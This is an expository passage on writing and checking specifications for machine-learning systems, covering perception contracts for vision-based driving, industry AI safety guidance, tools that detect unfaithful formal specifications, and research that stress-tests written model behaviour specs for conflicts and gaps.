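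Engineers can deal with this by measuring errors over whole encounters instead of single frames, or by making separate matrices for conditions such as night and rain. Both need much more data, and ruling out rare errors already takes millions of trials. When errors are measured over encounters, five frames of the same person count as only one trial. Tracking people from frame to frame also helps with brief misses, but not with a person the detector misses in every frame. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* leaves tracking for future work. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) reports that many of the methods it surveys still treat each frame separately.

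### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a bound on a vision component's errors that is enough to keep the system safe. Imagine a car 2 metres wide in a lane 4 metres wide, so that its centre can be up to 1 metre from the middle of the lane. Let $d$ be its true distance from the middle and $\hat{d}$ the network's estimate. In each step, the controller moves the car back by half the estimate, to $d - \hat{d}/2$. The car stays in its lane if

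$$-1 \le d - \frac{\hat{d}}{2} \le 1, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad 2d - 2 \le \hat{d} \le 2d + 2.$$

This range is the contract. In the middle of the lane, the estimate can be wrong by up to 2 metres in either direction. At the edge, where $d = 1$, it can be up to 3 metres too high but only 1 metre too low, because a low estimate makes the car correct too little. If the car starts in its lane and every estimate is within the range, the car never leaves the lane. The proof allows any sequence of permitted errors, so the errors can be correlated.

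Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give the general definition. Let $R$ be a set of safe states that the system should never leave, and $M(x)$ the estimates that the contract permits in state $x$. Let $h(x, e)$ be the network's estimate in state $x$ and conditions $e$, such as fog. The contract has to meet two conditions:

- Correctness: from every state $x$ in $R$, acting on any estimate in $M(x)$ keeps the system in $R$.
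- Conformance: $h(x, e)$ is in $M(x)$ for every $x$ in $R$ and every $e$ in the chosen range of conditions.

Engineers can often prove correctness, because it involves only the controller and the physics of the vehicle. They can test conformance but not prove it, because nobody has a formula for all the images a camera might take in a given state. The test compares the network's estimates with true values, which for a car's position can come from a simulator or extra sensors, so nobody has to label pictures.

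*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) tried this on a simulated electric car in a 4-metre lane. A network called LaneNet estimated the car's distance $d$ from the middle of the lane and its heading error $\psi$. The requirement was that $\sqrt{d^2 + \psi^2}$ not grow from one step to the next unless it stays below 1. The team collected 24,144 images with known positions, on roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn.

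They divided the possible positions and headings into 40 regions and had a program find a contract for each. One part of the program proposes a contract that includes the network's acceptable estimates. A solver then searches for an estimate that the contract permits but that would break the requirement. If it finds one, the first part proposes a new contract that excludes it.

The program succeeded in all 40 regions with the more detailed of two kinds of contract and speeds of 2.5 to 3 metres a second. But in ten of those regions, some of LaneNet's estimates on the collected images broke the requirement. The contracts exclude those estimates, so the network doesn't conform to the contracts there. For example, when the car was at the edge of the road and facing outwards, LaneNet often failed and the controller drove off the road.

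The team then tested the contracts on 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds each. In the regions where all the collected images had been safe, the contracts correctly sorted 99.9% of new estimates into safe and unsafe. In the other regions, the figure was 89%. These percentages measure how well the contracts distinguish safe estimates from unsafe ones, not how often the car is safe.

A contract can also guide a car while it drives, although the car's true state is unknown. Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse. Their program works out which true states are possible given the network's estimate, then acts as if the most dangerous one were true. They tested this in 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which the original system had become unsafe. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them, and the corrected journeys took only 2.8% longer on average. The researchers attribute the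 remaining failures to conformance problems, because the range of states learned from data did not always include the true one.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) starts without any data about the network. It assumes that TaxiNet could give any answer and derives the conditions its answers must meet to keep the aircraft safe. Developers can use these conditions as requirements before they have trained a network.

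### Operating conditions and official guidance

Both methods apply only to a stated range of conditions, which engineers call an operational design domain. Mitra and colleagues describe a procedure for finding this domain that starts with a wide range of conditions and narrows it until a contract meets both requirements. Researchers have used the procedure to find the lighting and sun angles in which a simulated aircraft can land safely.

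Industry guidance follows a similar order, starting with what the vehicle has to do, then the conditions it will meet, and then what the component must achieve. *DL-SPICE* (Li, Ramesh and Upadhyay, 2023) sets out a guideline that Ford, General Motors and Stellantis developed for suppliers of AI components. It calls for the operating domain, details of the training and test data, performance targets and monitoring after release. In one example, a camera system must detect cars and trucks up to 100 metres away in all weather, with at least 0.1 lux of light and less than 20 pixels of motion blur.

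The example doesn't state how many vehicles the system may miss, or for how many frames in a row. According to the guideline, the carmaker and supplier should add such targets, and it lists confusion matrices and recall among the possible measures. At the example's rate of ten frames a second, five missed frames in a row last half a second, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 7 metres in that time.

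ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the car industry's safety standards to AI. Developers who follow it derive an AI component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle and show that their data suit those requirements. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full international standard. ISO must review it within three years, by the end of 2027.

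The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers operating domains and risk assessment, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. It went out for consultation in November 2025 and was not yet binding. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the regulations for particular areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*).

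### Where a system's requirement is not enough

A proof of correctness covers only the modelled vehicle and road. If the model assumes dry asphalt, the proof doesn't apply to ice, however accurate the network is. Conformance tests have the same limit, because a network that met its contract in a simulator may break it on a real road. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore proposes checking the model again where the system will be used. Retraining the network also requires new conformance tests.

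Testing the system still depends on what counts as a "pedestrian". Instruments can supply the measurements needed for a taxiing aircraft, but a confusion matrix for pedestrians requires someone to decide which objects in the test data count. If the labels leave out people in wheelchairs, the calculated chance of stopping won't account for them. The requirement that the car does not hit anyone still includes them, so it gives engineers a reason to correct the labels.

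A general-purpose classifier is harder to specify because it has no single system to take requirements from. The same model could serve a picture library and a mushroom guide, but the two can tolerate very different errors. Its developer could publish a confusion matrix and let each user do the calculation. But for ImageNet's 1,000 classes the matrix has a million entries, and the validation set has only 50 pictures per class for estimating them. Users could merge classes they don't need to tell apart, so that a mushroom guide needs only "safe to eat" and "not safe to eat".

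The guide's maker would also have to model how the walker behaves. Whether the guide meets the requirement that nobody gets poisoned depends on whether people eat what the guide labels edible or ask an expert first. Engineers have good equations for how a car brakes, but no equally reliable way to predict what a person will do with an answer.

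## How can a specification itself be wrong?

A specification can be wrong, whether it concerns pixels, scenes or a whole system, because the people who write it can leave something out. Suppose a programmer specifies sorting only as "the output is in increasing order" and forgets to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. An empty list contains nothing out of order, so a program that always returns one meets this specification, and verification software would prove the program correct.

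A specification is faithful if it requires what its authors wanted. A proof can't establish faithfulness, because verification software only compares the program with the specification. With an unfaithful specification, as with a wrong answer key, a program can pass without doing the task. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of verified programs whose makers read their own specifications by hand and found that about a tenth were too weak and another sixth were badly translated from the task.

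### Translating a specification back into English

The team's tool, also called claimcheck, uses two language models to look for unfaithful specifications. The first receives only the specification and restates it in plain English. The second receives the original request and the restatement, but not the specification, and checks whether they mean the same thing. The work is split because a model asked to compare the request directly with the specification is biased by reading the request towards finding that they agree.

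In one example, the request is to remove the front element of a list. The specification looks right but has a wrong index. The restatement describes a list with every element except the last, so the second model reports a mismatch.

Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications. Of these, 362 come from textbook programs in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification. The rest are competition mathematics problems in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, three languages for computer-checked proofs. Most of the unfaithful pairs were made by introducing errors into faithful ones, for example by changing a number, so a model could score well just by spotting signs of editing. To prevent this, the team also rewrote many specifications without changing their meaning. These rewrites make up more than half of the faithful pairs.

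The score is the average of two shares: faithful specifications accepted and unfaithful ones rejected. Guessing gives 50%.

| Method | Dafny | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model compares both texts | 84.0% | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 88.9% | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% |
| claimcheck | 93.1% | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% |

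On Dafny, claimcheck rejected 94.5% of the unfaithful specifications, all of which pass verification, and accepted 91.7% of the faithful ones. Suppose a company has 1,000 specifications and 100 are unfaithful. At these rates, the tool would flag about 95 of the unfaithful ones and 75 of the faithful ones. A person could read about 170 specifications instead of 1,000 and miss five or six unfaithful ones.

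Most of the improvement comes from fewer false alarms. On Lean, claimcheck missed 11.6% of the unfaithful specifications, while the single model with the list missed 4.1%, so the simpler method is better there for someone who mainly worries about missed errors. The advantage also shrinks with a stronger model. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91% to 95% on its own, and a variant of claimcheck did about as well as the same model with the list. Many of the errors are also easy to find, since 92% of the unfaithful Isabelle statements negate the original.

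A tool like this is less useful for a partial specification, which is deliberately narrower than the task. It could report that a model can give the same answer in frost without recognising cars, but the engineers already know that. They need to know which bad models their specification still allows.

### A specification for a car recogniser

Suppose an engineer wants a model for a car's braking system that answers "car" or "no car". The engineer starts by requiring local robustness, which means that small changes to any test image must not change the answer. This rules out models that change their answer when an image is altered in ways too small to see. But a constant classifier, which always answers "car", also meets the requirement. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) call such a classifier "trivially perturbation-robust" in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded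 Adversarial Robustness*.

Making the clause stricter makes this worse. Suppose it requires that, for every possible image, the answer stay the same when each colour value changes by up to 8 of its 256 levels. Any picture can be turned into any other in 32 such steps, so all pictures must get the same answer. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, criticise this kind of definition, which only a constant classifier can meet.

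Next, the engineer adds prediction-preservation, which requires answers to stay stable under changes that people tolerate, such as frost. The constant classifier passes again, because its answers never change.

Correctness-preservation uses labels, but it only compares a model's accuracy on altered images with its accuracy on the originals. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a network meets the requirement with an accuracy of 33%, because it gets one of three original pictures right and a third of the brightened or darkened versions.

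The engineer therefore needs a fixed standard, such as 95% accuracy on equal numbers of pictures with and without a car. A classifier that always answers "car" gets 50% on this test and fails. Without the equal numbers it could pass, for example on street footage in which 96% of the frames contain a car. But measuring accuracy requires labelled examples again, with the same problems as before. If most of the car pictures show a road and most of the others don't, a model that detects roads can pass.

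An abstention clause like the one in the bird-or-bicycle contest can exclude the road detector. The model may answer "unsure" for at most 20% of ordinary pictures, but it must never confidently contradict unanimous human judges. The road detector breaks this rule when it answers "no car" for a car on a lawn. The engineer must also change the accuracy clause to exclude pictures where the model answers "unsure". A model can then pass by answering "unsure" whenever something hides part of a car, as long as this happens in at most 20% of ordinary pictures.

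That model would be useless in traffic, where a parked van often hides half of the car behind it and the model would answer "unsure". The engineer adds a system-level clause requiring the vehicle to stop for any car in its path and not to brake needlessly. The vehicle may hit the half-hidden car if it ignores "unsure", but if it brakes for "unsure", it will stop beside every row of parked cars.

The table adds the clauses in order. Each model in the last column passes every clause up to that row.

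| Clause added | Unwanted model it excludes | Unwanted model that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | Changes its answer after an invisible change | Always answers "car" |
| Prediction-preservation | Changes its answer in frost | Always answers "car" |
| 95% accuracy on balanced, labelled pictures | Always answers "car" | Detects roads |
| Abstention, with no confident mistakes | Detects roads | Is "unsure" about every partly hidden car |
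| Safe braking in a list of driving situations | Is "unsure" about every partly hidden car | Is "unsure" about overturned cars, which the list leaves out |

### Finding the faults

The easiest fault to find in a specification is that a trivial model can satisfy it. An engineer can write several deliberately bad models, such as one that always answers "car" and one that always answers "unsure", and check whether any of them passes. Amster and colleagues describe AlphaVerus, a system that tests specifications for ordinary programs in the same way, by trying to write a trivial program that meets them.

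Uncovered cases, such as the overturned car, are harder to find because nobody has thought of them. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that people want a classifier to withstand changes in contrast, rotations, Instagram filters and much else, but can't specify them all. Developers can look for gaps by training two models that both meet the specification and examining the images on which they disagree. If one answer is clearly wrong, the specification needs another clause. This method misses mistakes that both models make.

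Clauses conflict when no model can meet all of them. For example, robustness around every possible image requires the model to give every image the same label, which the accuracy clause forbids. To show a conflict, an engineer needs a case where the clauses require incompatible answers, such as two nearly identical pictures with different correct labels.

Developers can also tune a model to meet the literal terms of a specification but not its purpose. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed that robust networks can keep the same answer even when an image has changed enough to need a different one. One network that reads handwritten digits had a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. But when images were altered by hand within this limit,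 people saw a different digit in 88% of cases, and the network agreed with people on only 12% of the altered images. A model that never changed its answer could do no better, so the network was keeping its answers fixed, as its certification required.

A better measure of distance would fix this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With a perfect measure, every picture of a car would be closer to every other picture of a car than to any picture without one. A program could then classify a new picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

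To detect tuning, testers need cases that developers did not use in training, and people who judge the answers without using the specification. Tramèr and colleagues got such judgments by asking people which digit they saw.

### Written behaviour documents

The largest specifications in use for AI models are written in ordinary language. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models set out how a model should behave, including when to refuse a request and how to handle conflicting instructions. Companies use such documents to train and evaluate models.

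Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched model specifications for conflicts and gaps. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. Language models then wrote requests that put the two values in each pair in tension. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting that promises, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by half. A good employee follows instructions but also protects the company from bad decisions, and this request puts those two duties in conflict.

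The team also wrote versions of each request that favoured one value, which gave over 410,000 scenarios, and selected about 300,000 varied ones. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. Another model scored each answer from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favouring it. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the models' scores on the two values, their disagreement is

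$$D = \max(s_1, s_2).$$

A $D$ of 1.5 or more means that at least two models differ by 3 points or more on one of the values. At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the twelve models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

Disagreement between companies may just reflect different policies. Zhang and colleagues therefore also checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's document. An answer failed if at least two of three judge models found it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table shows the results for 1,000 scenarios of each kind.

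| Scenarios | All five models pass | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Strong disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When models give varied answers, at least one should be more likely to be acceptable. Zhang and colleagues therefore suspect a problem in the specification when the models disagree and still all fail. All five models failed in 9.7% of scenarios with the highest levels of disagreement, compared with 0.7% of those with the lowest.

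They found one conflict when a request for information had both dangerous and legitimate research uses. Refusing broke the principle "assume best intentions", and answering broke the safety rules. They also found a gap when a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. All the models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges rated all the answers equally compliant.

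This evidence is indirect, because difficult requests could cause both disagreement and failure even if the document were consistent. Each pair of judges also gave the same verdict on only 68% to 77% of answers. If one judge's objection is enough for an answer to fail, the 9.7% rises to 49.4%. Some of the judges' disagreement comes from unclear wording. For example, one user wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the judges differed on whether leaving out established science breaks the rule about accuracy. Since the team designed every scenario to be difficult, none of these rates measures how often such problems occur in ordinary use.

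### Checking the text directly

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, examine the specification instead of models' behaviour. They point out that a model may have trained on an older version, and that models may all resolve a conflict the same way, so no disagreement appears.

The VeriSpec method divided the August 2026 version of OpenAI's document into 405 rules, each with a condition and a required behaviour. Comparing every pair would take over 80,000 checks, so the method sorted related rules into 32 groups. It compared only rules of equal authority, because the document already states which level takes priority. A language model, Claude Opus 5, then searched each group for conflicts. For each conflict reported, the model had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules applied and show that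 nothing else in the document resolved the problem.

VeriSpec reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them. When the same model didn't have to give evidence, it reported 221 conflicts, and the reviewers confirmed three. In one confirmed conflict, a user asks for comments to be added to some broken code and wants only the code back. One rule forbids changes the user didn't ask for, while another calls for code that runs. In a second confirmed conflict, a developer's program needs only the translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One rule forbids comments on the translation, while another requires the model to point out false premises.

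At least one of the five conflicts is doubtful. In it, a mother who has put her child at risk asks for reassurance that she isn't a bad mother. According to Xie and colleagues, one rule permits polite reassurance and another forbids flattery. But a model can follow both rules by not offering reassurance, so they don't conflict by the paper's own definition. VeriSpec may also have missed other conflicts in the document. OpenAI responded positively to the report and began internal discussions.

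Companies can combine the two approaches by having several models apply written rules to real conversations and looking for disagreements. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) recommends using models from different companies, because related models share biases and may apply an unclear rule in the same way.

### Can properties replace labelled examples?

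Two properties can specify sorting without any labelled examples. Some requirements for vision systems come close to this. Perception contracts don't need labelled pictures, and neither does prediction-preservation, which Hu and colleagues recommend when labels are unavailable. Alberti and colleagues want richer languages so that engineers can verify many more properties, but they accept that a full specification is often impractical for images.

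The opposing view is that properties can supplement labelled examples but not replace them. Even measuring certified accuracy requires labels as well as robustness proofs. Proving an answer correct would require access to the right answer while the model is in use, and Brau and colleagues write that no current method comes close.

OpenAI's experience with its Model Spec supports this view. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe a test with 596 prompts, on which OpenAI's models complied with the Model Spec 72% to 89% of the time. They write that the document should in theory be enough for a model to grade the answers, but grading improved when people added or checked a short note for each prompt on what counts as compliance. People checked those notes by labelling sample answers as compliant or non-compliant, so the written specification led to another set of labelled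 examples.

For classifying photographs, the second view is right about properties that only compare a model's answers with each other. If a car recogniser meets such properties, it will still meet them after its two answers are swapped, because any two answers that matched before still match. But the swapped version labels every car "no car" and everything else "car". Showing which version is right requires something outside the model, such as a label, a human judge or a sensor.

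Properties can still reduce the number of labels needed. A single labelled picture of a car distinguishes a perfect recogniser from one that is always wrong, and prediction-preservation extends that label to many versions of the picture with frost, blur or noise. But if the car is on a road, the picture can't reveal that a classifier is detecting roads instead of cars, so someone has to think of photographing a car elsewhere, such as on a lawn.
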